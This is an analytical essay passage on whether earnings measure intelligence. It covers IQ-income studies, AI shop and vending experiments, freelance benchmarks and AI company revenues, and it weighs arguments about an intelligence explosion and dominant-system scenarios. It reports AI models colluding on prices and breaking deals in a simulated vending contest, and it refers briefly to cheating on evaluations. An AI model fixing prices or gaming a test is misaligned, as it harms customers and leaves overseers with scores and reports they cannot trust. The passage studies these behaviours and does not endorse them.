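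Such a group differs from other people in more than ability, because its members had families and teachers who entered them for the test. Comparing members with each other avoids much of this problem. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) compared 1,975 members by their scores at 13 and found that differences within the top 1 per cent predicted who would earn a doctorate, a patent, a high income or tenure at a leading university. Terviö cites Finnish evidence from a broader population, in which about 7 per cent of men with the top score on a visual puzzle test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

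An older project shows that a high cut-off can miss some people who go on to do exceptional work. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected more than 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them through life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys his team had tested and left out, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, both won the prize for physics. Two cases prove little, but we should expect such misses when the able children below a cut-off far outnumber those above it.

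### National test scores

The benefits of intelligence may go largely to other people, as they did with Trevithick. Dwarkesh cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with its prosperity. Jones estimates that one extra IQ point is associated with about 1 per cent more pay for an individual, and one extra point in a country's average with about 6 per cent more income per person. Compounded over ten points, these differences grow to 10 per cent and 79 per cent.

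Jones suggests several reasons in *Hive Mind* (2015). People with higher scores save more, which gives a country more capital. They also cooperate more. Jones compared decades of experiments at American colleges that used the *prisoner's dilemma*, and found more cooperation at colleges with higher SAT scores. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Finally, a single mistake can ruin some products. If ten workers each do their step correctly 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the products will work. If each gets it right 99 per cent of the time, 90 per cent will. A 4 per cent increase in each worker's reliability therefore gives the factory 50 per cent more working products.

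Part of the contrast between people and nations comes from averaging. If intelligence affected only a person's own income, and only slightly, the correlation between national averages could still be close to 1, because individual luck largely cancels out over a million people. A strong national correlation is therefore no evidence that one person's intelligence benefits others. The comparison of 6 per cent with 1 per cent is better evidence because it concerns the size of the effect.

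The 6 per cent depends on poor data. Much of this research uses national IQ figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002. They had test results for only 81 of their 185 countries and guessed the rest from neighbouring ones. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed the African studies and criticised how Lynn and Vanhanen had chosen among them. Wicherts's team calculated an average for sub-Saharan Africa more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's, and doubted that the tests measured the same ability there as in Europe. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann avoided these figures by using international school tests in mathematics and science, and still found that countries with higher scores grew faster.

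Better data don't establish cause and effect. Prosperous countries can afford better food, medicine and schools, all of which raise test scores and probably contributed to the long rise in performance on IQ tests. Institutions can also make a country rich or poor regardless of its people's abilities. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and by most estimates the South's income per person is now more than 20 times the North's. Jones may be right that clever neighbours make people richer, but we can't tell from the national figures by how much.

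### Groups that work together

Researchers can separate cause from effect more easily in experiments with small groups, because they decide who works with whom. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and sharing out limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation. This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members and with the intelligence of the cleverest member. It was higher in groups that had more women, took more equal turns in conversation, and had members who were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

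Other researchers have disputed almost every part of this finding, which, if correct, would mean that improving a committee's conversation does more good than adding a genius. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three similar studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several studies, including the original one, and found little support for a general factor in group performance.

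*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), a reply by Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups. The data again showed a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. The pooled result is stronger evidence than three small studies, but the team that proposed the idea had studied many of the groups itself. The tasks were also short and involved strangers, who had no chance to develop the trust and division of labour that a real organisation depends on.

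### What culture accumulates

Henrich attributes human success, over a much longer period, to the knowledge people accumulate over generations. He argues that a group's technology depends on how many people it has and how well they learn from one another.

He illustrates this with two imaginary peoples. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance and ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time. If *a* is the chance of making the invention alone and *n* is the number of friends, the share of people who end up with it, *q*, settles where

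q = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − q/2)ⁿ]

The second part is the chance that someone fails to invent it but learns it from at least one friend. The share is 18 per cent for the Geniuses and 99.9 per cent for the Butterflies. Giving each Genius a second friend would raise their share to 48 per cent.

The example is persuasive about how inventions spread, but it understates what intelligence does, because even the Butterflies find this invention quite often. If the invention were 10,000 times harder to find and each people numbered 1,000, the Geniuses would take about 100 generations to find it and the Butterflies about 10,000. But the Geniuses would probably soon lose it again, since each of them would teach it to only half a person on average. In this model, a more intelligent people discovers things sooner, but whether they keep a discovery depends on how many friends they have.

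There is some evidence that larger populations have more kinds of tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten societies in Oceania used at the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The sample is small, however, and Mark Collard and colleagues found no such pattern among hunter-gatherers.

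Experiments with children and apes support the part of the theory about learning. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. Our advantage at that age therefore seems to lie largely in learning from others, which is itself a mental ability.

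### Beyond the human range

The studies of income and achievement all compare people with other people, so they may understate what intelligence does, as in the village where every trader can count. Strenze's figures give an idea of how large the understatement could be. Suppose that one standard deviation of ability adds 0.2 standard deviations of income, and that luck and everything else stay the same. If people differed ten times as much in ability, the correlation between ability and income would rise from 0.2 to about 0.9.

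That calculation assumes that each step up brings as much as the last, which the human data can't establish. Suppose each standard deviation multiplies income by 1.2. Someone 4 standard deviations above average would then earn about twice the average, and a mind 30 standard deviations above, if the scale meant anything there, would earn 237 times the average. But the benefit might stop growing at 4, and then the mind at 30 would earn no more than the person at 4. The two assumptions give the same predictions for nearly everyone who has ever taken a test, so studying more people won't tell us which is right.

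## Whether earning money is a good test of machine intelligence

We can give a machine some money and see what it earns, whereas studies of people can't show what a more capable machine would earn. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed such a test. An AI system would get $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to choose a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate, advertise and sell, while people stepped in only for formalities such as opening a bank account. Suleyman offered this as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human in conversation.

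Turning $100,000 into $1 million would be impressive, because an AI system would need many different abilities in a market that nobody had simplified for it. But a system could also pass this test by luck. In a fair game of chance, someone who starts with $100,000 and keeps betting until they have either $1 million or nothing has a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million. If a hundred AI systems took the test by gambling, about ten would pass, although on average the hundred would make no money. A tester would therefore need to average the results of many attempts, including those that ended in bankruptcy.

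A failure is just as hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same test. Most experienced shopkeepers couldn't multiply their money by ten in a few months either, so a machine could match them at business and still fail.

The test would also get harder each time a system passed it. Suppose a system discovers that folding dog bowls sell well. Its owner could run a thousand copies of the system the next day, but they would all be selling bowls to the same customers. By McCloskey's argument about recipes for profit, the thousandth copy would earn very little, though it would be as intelligent as the first.

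### A profit threshold for AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a practical reason to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would last only until OpenAI achieved it. In his history of this clause on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The report described an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

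Lawyers may like this definition because accountants can measure profits but not intelligence. But large profits don't require intelligent machines. Saudi Aramco has made more than $100 billion in a single year by selling oil. A rival's price cut could also delay AGI under this definition by reducing OpenAI's profits, even if its models stayed the same.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since dropped this financial test. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another amended agreement, which it described as a simplification and which replaced the panel's judgement with fixed dates. Directions on Microsoft (2026) explains that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, whatever progress its technology makes, and that Microsoft's licence runs through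 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

### Who gets the money

Suleyman's test measures what a system earns when it acts alone, while the Microsoft clause measured what a system's owner could earn from it. Neither measures what the system's users gain, which may be the largest of the three.

Suppose a model can draft a contract that a customer would pay up to $1,000 for, and running the model costs $5. If only one company has such a model, it might charge $900, gaining $895 and leaving the customer $100 better off. If several companies have equally good models, competition might push the price down to $10, and then the company gains $5 and the customer $990. The model does the same work in both cases, and none of the money goes to the model itself.

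An owner can also benefit from a system without selling it, for example by using it to help design the next one, and this benefit does not appear as revenue.

### Shops with an AI manager

The best-known experiments with AI systems that act on their own involve selling snacks. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI systems run businesses, handled the physical work. The first phase went badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees also talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

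In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and software for keeping track of customers, and the business expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. But The Decoder reports that legal obstacles and manipulation by customers were still serious problems.

Project Vend shows that an AI system can run a small shop at a profit, with help. It is weaker evidence of how the system, Claudius, compares with people, because Anthropic judged it against expectations of a human manager and didn't have a person run a matching shop. The customers were also unusual, since many worked for Anthropic and enjoyed trying to trick Claudius. Anthropic changed the models and the software at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence and how much from better record-keeping.

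Andon Labs has since tried something closer to Suleyman's test. In April 2026 it opened a real shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, a three-year lease, and a starting budget of $100,000.

A simulation avoids some of these difficulties because a tester can run the same year repeatedly. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model manages an imaginary vending machine. In the original version, from early 2025, the best model of the time averaged more than $2,000 but did badly in some runs. The only person who tried it turned $500 into $844 in five hours of play, which is too little data for a reliable human baseline.

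The second version is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which the model has to manage stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations, and some suppliers try to take advantage of it. Each model's score is its average over five runs. At launch, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year.

The latest results come from a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the $63,000, because rivals on the same street take some of the customers.

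The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they started to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States. A high balance may therefore include profits that no honest owner would want, and a tester has to decide whether to count them, much as METR had to decide whether to count cheating.

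### Trading contests

Trading seems to be the purest test, because anyone with an account can take part and the score is money. In autumn 2025 a company called Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each got $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made money and four lost it, including GPT-5, which lost more than half. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the scores from any contest of this kind would be hard to interpret in the same way.

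Suppose a trader really is good enough to beat the market by 10 percentage points a year on average, and luck typically moves her result by 20 points in either direction. Over n years, the effect of luck on her average shrinks to

20 ÷ √n

Her advantage takes 16 years to become twice as large as the typical effect of luck. A two-week contest can reveal a trader who takes reckless risks, but it can hardly identify a good one. Someone will also come first even if no contestant has any skill.

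The human baseline in trading is the market price. Trading profits therefore measure how far a trader is ahead of the competition rather than how good her forecasts are, as McCloskey's argument implies.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI system can do work that somebody has already paid a person to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale Labs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, game development and video animation. They total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project.

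According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The main score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a paying client would accept it.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the new record to Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. The testers also improved the *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job, so some of the rise may come from that.

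An AI that succeeds at 16 per cent of freelance projects won't necessarily earn 16 per cent of a freelancer's income, because clients have to check its work. Suppose a client has a project worth $600, can run the AI for almost nothing, and spends $60 worth of time checking the result. If the AI succeeds 16.1 per cent of the time, trying it is worth about $97 on average, which leaves $37 after checking. At 8.3 per cent, trying it is worth only about $50, which is less than the cost of checking. On these figures, a model earns nothing until its success rate passes 10 per cent. Earnings can therefore stay flat for years while ability rises steadily, then jump after a small further improvement.

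A model would be much better at earning money if it could predict which projects it can complete. A freelancer who could do only 39 of the 240 projects, but knew which ones, could make a modest living by accepting only those. If the freelancer accepted all 240, they would disappoint five out of six clients and soon run out of work.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want, and persuade them to pay.

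### What AI companies earn

The sums are far larger when people sell access to the systems. The two biggest specialist AI companies reported or reportedly had these results:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same period | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

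Anthropic's quarterly figures come from a filing with the American financial regulator, summarised in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The regulator requires an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not the quarterly ones, so it is safest to treat the quarterly figures as unaudited. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026).

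OpenAI's figures are less certain. Bloomberg got the revenue figure in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) from one unnamed person. The article also warns that the two companies have counted revenue differently. The operating loss in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) comes from The Information, which also cited an unnamed source.

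Annualised revenue isn't money a company has received. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) explains that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The November figure comes from unnamed people, though OpenAI's finance chief publicly gave nearly the same figure for the end of September. Anthropic's $81 billion comes from its own filings, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026).

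These revenues show that customers want what the models can do, but they are a poor guide to how intelligent the models are. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the spring and a loss of $567 million in the summer, and nobody thinks Claude became less capable in between. Nolan reports that the company mainly blames the price of computing power it rented at short notice, and that its costs also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made a profit. OpenAI had lower sales and lost far more, but its models are not much worse than Anthropic's, if they are worse at all.

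Revenue also leaves out people who use a model for free, who presumably benefit from it too. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users.

### What users gain

Users' gains are the hardest of the three quantities to measure. One method is to survey firms and count how many say AI has affected their profits.

That count could stay flat while the benefit grew, because a firm that gained $1 million last year and $50 million this year counts once in each year's survey. Such surveys also rely on managers' estimates and leave out gains that firms pass on to customers. If every accountancy firm halves its costs and then halves its prices, its clients benefit and no firm reports higher profits.

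Another method is to look at what workers produce, but the answer depends on which stage of the work one looks at.

Suppose writing code takes half of the time that programmers need to release a piece of software, and AI makes the writing three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole job then becomes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5 times as fast

which is an increase of 50 per cent. Someone who timed only the coding would say that AI had tripled the programmers' productivity. A large gain in one skill can therefore produce a much smaller gain in output, even if the AI does that skill superbly. How many people download the software depends on something else again, because they have only so much time for new programs.

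Customers' spending is more direct evidence that they gain something. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Some may be experimenting or following fashion, but it would be odd for so many to increase their spending so much if they were getting nothing.

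### Missing abilities or missing opportunities

Patel takes AI companies' low earnings as evidence that their systems lack abilities that human workers have. Office workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies collect a tiny fraction of that. He argues that if the systems were like people on a server, firms would take them on faster than they hire people. Hiring a stranger is slow and risky, whereas an AI could read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that found a good one could copy it.

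He thinks language models lack the ability to learn on the job. A new employee may be of little use for months, but she learns which customers complain and what her boss dislikes, and she rarely keeps repeating the same mistake. A language model can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't normally build up skill from its work the way she does.

The gap between AI revenue and human wages is a weaker argument than it looks, because AI may do the same work for much less money. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest quarterly revenues, annualized, total about $108 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of a $20 trillion wage bill. But if AI did each $1,000 job for $10, that $108 billion would pay for work that used to cost $10.8 trillion. Nobody believes AI already does that much work, but we can't infer how much it does from how much people spend on it.

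AI may also earn little for reasons other than a lack of ability. Firms may be slow to reorganise. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories didn't get the full benefit of electric motors until about 40 years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around the motors. An AI system can't sign a lease or own a company, so somebody else has to agree to each step. It also has no savings, and even a very good manager can't turn a shop that starts with a few hundred dollars of snacks into a supermarket chain in a year. Finally, competition may pass the gains to customers.

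Competition clearly explains some of it. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts removed only about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. But prices might be much higher if Anthropic had no rivals, and the filing can't show how much higher.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for missing abilities, because it rules out most other explanations. The AI doesn't need money, a signature or a patient employer, and nobody undercuts its price, yet it still fails on five projects out of six. But this doesn't support Patel's explanation very well, since a freelancer on a one-off project has little time to learn on the job either. Claudius's mistake with the Irn-Bru also had nothing to do with capital or the law, and a new human shop assistant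 would probably have accepted the $100 on the first day.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that earnings will rise after a different change:

| Main cause of low earnings | What should raise them |
|---|---|
| No learning on the job | A way for the same system to build up skill from its work |
| Slow adoption | Time for firms to reorganise around the same model |
| No legal standing | A person who signs whatever the system asks |
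| Lack of capital | More money to start with |
| Competition | Rivals losing access to equally good models |

Recent sales figures seem to offer a test of slow adoption. If customers were still learning to use the models they had, their spending should have kept growing even without a better model. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, but that its annualised revenue then stalled for two months, which people familiar with the matter blame largely on the disappointing GPT-6.2. That suggests customers are waiting for more capable models. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, so customers as a group were still spending more, and some may just have switched from OpenAI. Following firms that keep the same model for two years would be more informative, because it would show whether their gains continue to grow.

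A fair experiment for systems that act alone would need several hundred small shops, half with AI managers and half with human ones. All would have the same starting money and suppliers, and an assistant who signs any lawful document the manager asks for. If the AI-run shops matched the human-run shops in the first month and then fell steadily behind, the most likely reason would be that the human managers were learning and the AI managers weren't. If the AI-run shops trailed by the same amount from the start, the AI managers would be missing something other than the ability to learn. If they kept up all year, the low earnings of AI systems elsewhere would probably come from a lack of money, permission or willing customers.

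The experimenters could then give some managers ten times as much money, and put several AI shops on the same street in some towns but only one in others. If a lone AI shop did well but five on one street made almost nothing, the cause would be competition, and the experimenters could check whether the missing profits had gone to the neighbours as lower grocery bills.

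## What each view implies for superintelligence scenarios

Experiments with shops can show what today's AI systems lack, but predictions about superintelligence concern machines that don't exist yet. Four scenarios dominate the debate, and each requires something different of intelligence:

| Scenario | What happens | What intelligence has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI systems design better AI systems, faster and faster | Something that skill at designing AI can keep increasing |
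| One dominant system | A single system overpowers everyone else | Skill at gaining power, far ahead of everyone else's |
| AI collectives | Large groups of AI systems outcompete people | Ordinary working ability that is cheap to copy and coordinate |
| Normal technology | AI changes society gradually, as electricity did | Skill that has its effects only as people and institutions adopt it |

None of the four requires intelligence without limit. They differ in which abilities have to improve, how quickly, and compared with whose.

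### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published the classic argument in 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
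4. Those machines could design better ones still, so machine intelligence would "explode" and leave ours far behind.

Good's definition makes the first machine superb at everything, including designing machines, but it doesn't cover the machines that follow. If they are better only at designing machines, the process could run for many generations without producing a better doctor or politician. Good infers skill at design from general intelligence. An explosion of general intelligence also requires the reverse inference, that greater skill at design brings greater skill at everything else.

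Suppose each new machine is 20 per cent better than the last at designing chips and programs, which it can test overnight. After 20 generations, the machines are about 38 times as good at design. But finding out which customers repay their loans takes years of lending, so the same machines may have hardly improved at the village trader's job. The goal-achievement view gives some reason to expect more improvement, because memory and foresight help in many environments and a good designer would improve both. On the bounded-skill view, we would have to test the machines at lending to find out whether they had improved at it.

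In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that the argument needs only one self-amplifying ability, not general intelligence. A system with more of this ability is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Skill at designing AI might be such an ability. Chalmers adds a separate premise that large enough increases in this ability also bring increases in other abilities we care about, such as science or persuasion.

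Chalmers's version therefore survives the objection that intelligence has no single scale. But the correlation between design ability and the other abilities would have to hold far beyond anything yet observed. The correlations among language models' benchmark scores give his argument some support, though the models have similar designs and training.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that design skill amplifies itself. Chalmers had supported it with the example of Turing, whose seemingly small advantage over an average person let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing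 computers, so the example concerns design skill, not intelligence. And Turing's machines may have been unable to design anything, in which case they don't show that the process would continue. These are good replies to the example, but the claim could still be true of machines that can design their successors.

### Whether improvements keep paying for themselves

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the main question as the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. A system uses its thinking to improve its own hardware or programs, which lets it do more or better thinking. The returns are how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

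A nuclear chain reaction has the same structure. Suppose one unit of improvement leads to another k units, which lead to k² units, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is

1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total gain levels off at twice the original improvement if k is 0.5, and at ten times if k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or more, the improvements never run out. A modest error in measuring k could therefore change the forecast from a useful boost to an explosion.

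Yudkowsky took human evolution as some evidence for high returns to better brains. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and he saw no sign that the later gains required far more selection pressure than the earlier ones. This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to our level. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI could use its gains to improve itself further, because the brains improved through natural selection and had no part in designing the improvements.

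Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level. He objects to the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing until they exceeded us by as much as we exceed mice. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he cites a 1960 model that extrapolated past population growth to an infinite population by 2026.

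One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas and not from who is looking for them.

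Genewein and colleagues reply that the supply of researchers could change too. They estimate that *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the programs that run on it, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. The chip industry took four decades to increase its research effort that much. They admit that the extra researchers would help only with the thinking, not with the experiments.

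Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes. New chip factories, mines and power stations all take time to build. Transistors also can't shrink much further, because they are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks.

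The chess evidence, however, depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's challenge still stands in part, because believers need to say which measure of intelligence grows explosively and why that growth would matter.

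### Limits set by data

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses growth in intelligence as the design effort applied to a system divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement:

rate of growth = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

If a system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines the case where recalcitrance also rises with intelligence. Suppose a system starts at 1 unit of intelligence and supplies effort equal to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 2, the system reaches about 148 units after ten years. If recalcitrance is always 1 more than the system's intelligence, it also starts at 2, but the system reaches only about 9 units in the same time and never grows by more than one unit a year.

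Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system can only improve its predictions so far on its own. It can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions, or using better data. But its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect, its hardware limits its speed, and it needs evidence to tell which starting assumptions are better. That leaves data, which it has to collect from the outside world, however long it thinks.

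This is a strong argument against the idea that a machine could become all-knowing by rewriting its own code. It is a weaker argument against a large improvement, because the limits on accuracy and speed may be far above present systems. Machines can also generate some of the data they need. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself, and suggest that language models could learn from their own best answers. That works well where a computer can check the answer, but it won't reveal facts about the village. If Benthall is right, an intelligence explosion is therefore more likely to be uneven, with mathematics and programming far ahead of fields that need slow observation.

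### Growth rates and generation times

Ord's central equation relates the growth of a capability A to its current level:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

The constant k sets the speed. The exponent r determines how strongly present capability speeds up further progress, and it makes an enormous difference. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the cases look like this:

| r | Kind of growth | A after 0.9 years | A after 0.99 years |
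|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| 0 | Linear | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 1/2 | Between linear and exponential | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | 100 |

In the last case, A would be infinite after exactly one year. Mathematicians call such a point a *singularity*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the equation might describe a machine's progress well for a while, until some limit slows it.

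This can happen even if ideas get harder to find. Ord describes a model in which AI programs do research as well as people, and doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many. Suppose twice as many researchers get only 41 per cent more done in the same time, because they partly duplicate one another's work. If the doubling also makes further improvements 30 per cent harder to find, the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty and progress speeds up. If it makes them 50 per cent harder to find, progress slows down.

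None of the researchers in this model has to become more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says we still have no good model of an actual intelligence explosion. This version fits the bounded-skill view well, since it requires only human-level skill at AI research and a way to make that skill cheaper.

Ord's main contribution is to take account of the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the *generation time*. The equation assumes that A improves continuously, but a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can help with the next one. Suppose r is 2, as in the last row of the table, but improvements arrive once a year. Each year, A increases by its own square:

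1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806

This is still faster than exponential growth, but A is 2 after the first year instead of infinite, and remains finite in every later year. Ord proves that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the rounds have to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined such a case in 1985. If artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and therefore of their own work, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years, including the first.

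Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some changes to the software around a model take seconds, but better training takes months and a new way of making chips may take decades. He expects growth to speed up as machines replace people in the process, settle at a fast exponential rate, and then level off. If each doubling in Solomonoff's example took at least a month, speed could still grow up to 4,096-fold a year until it reached some other limit. Ruling out a singularity is therefore little comfort, since Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

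The choice of measure also matters. The average time between a machine's mistakes, like Hutter's converted chess scores, can become infinite just because the machine has perfected one kind of task. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. A model with an infinite horizon might do every test task perfectly and still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

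Parts of the feedback loop already exist. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that search for better model designs, adjust training settings and help lay out computer chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is much of the work of training a model. In most of these examples, people still choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer.

In 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of that research. AI can do part of the work without doubling the pace. By Amdahl's law, if AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. The speed-up could then grow quickly, reaching tenfold at nine tenths of the work, so slow progress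 early on is only weak evidence about later stages.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Observing growth over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns might rise or fall later. He recommends measuring generation times as well, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them.

Genewein and colleagues are most concerned about evaluation. Designers can't improve a machine without knowing which changes make it better, and nobody has a fast, reliable test of general ability above the human level. Without one, a self-improvement loop might stall, or might raise the machine's scores while making it worse at everything else. This is a practical form of the objection that open-ended growth needs a stated goal. An intelligence explosion would be most plausible in skills with fast and accurate tests, so someone who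 holds the bounded-skill view can accept an explosion in AI design while doubting that it would extend to politics.

### One system against everyone else

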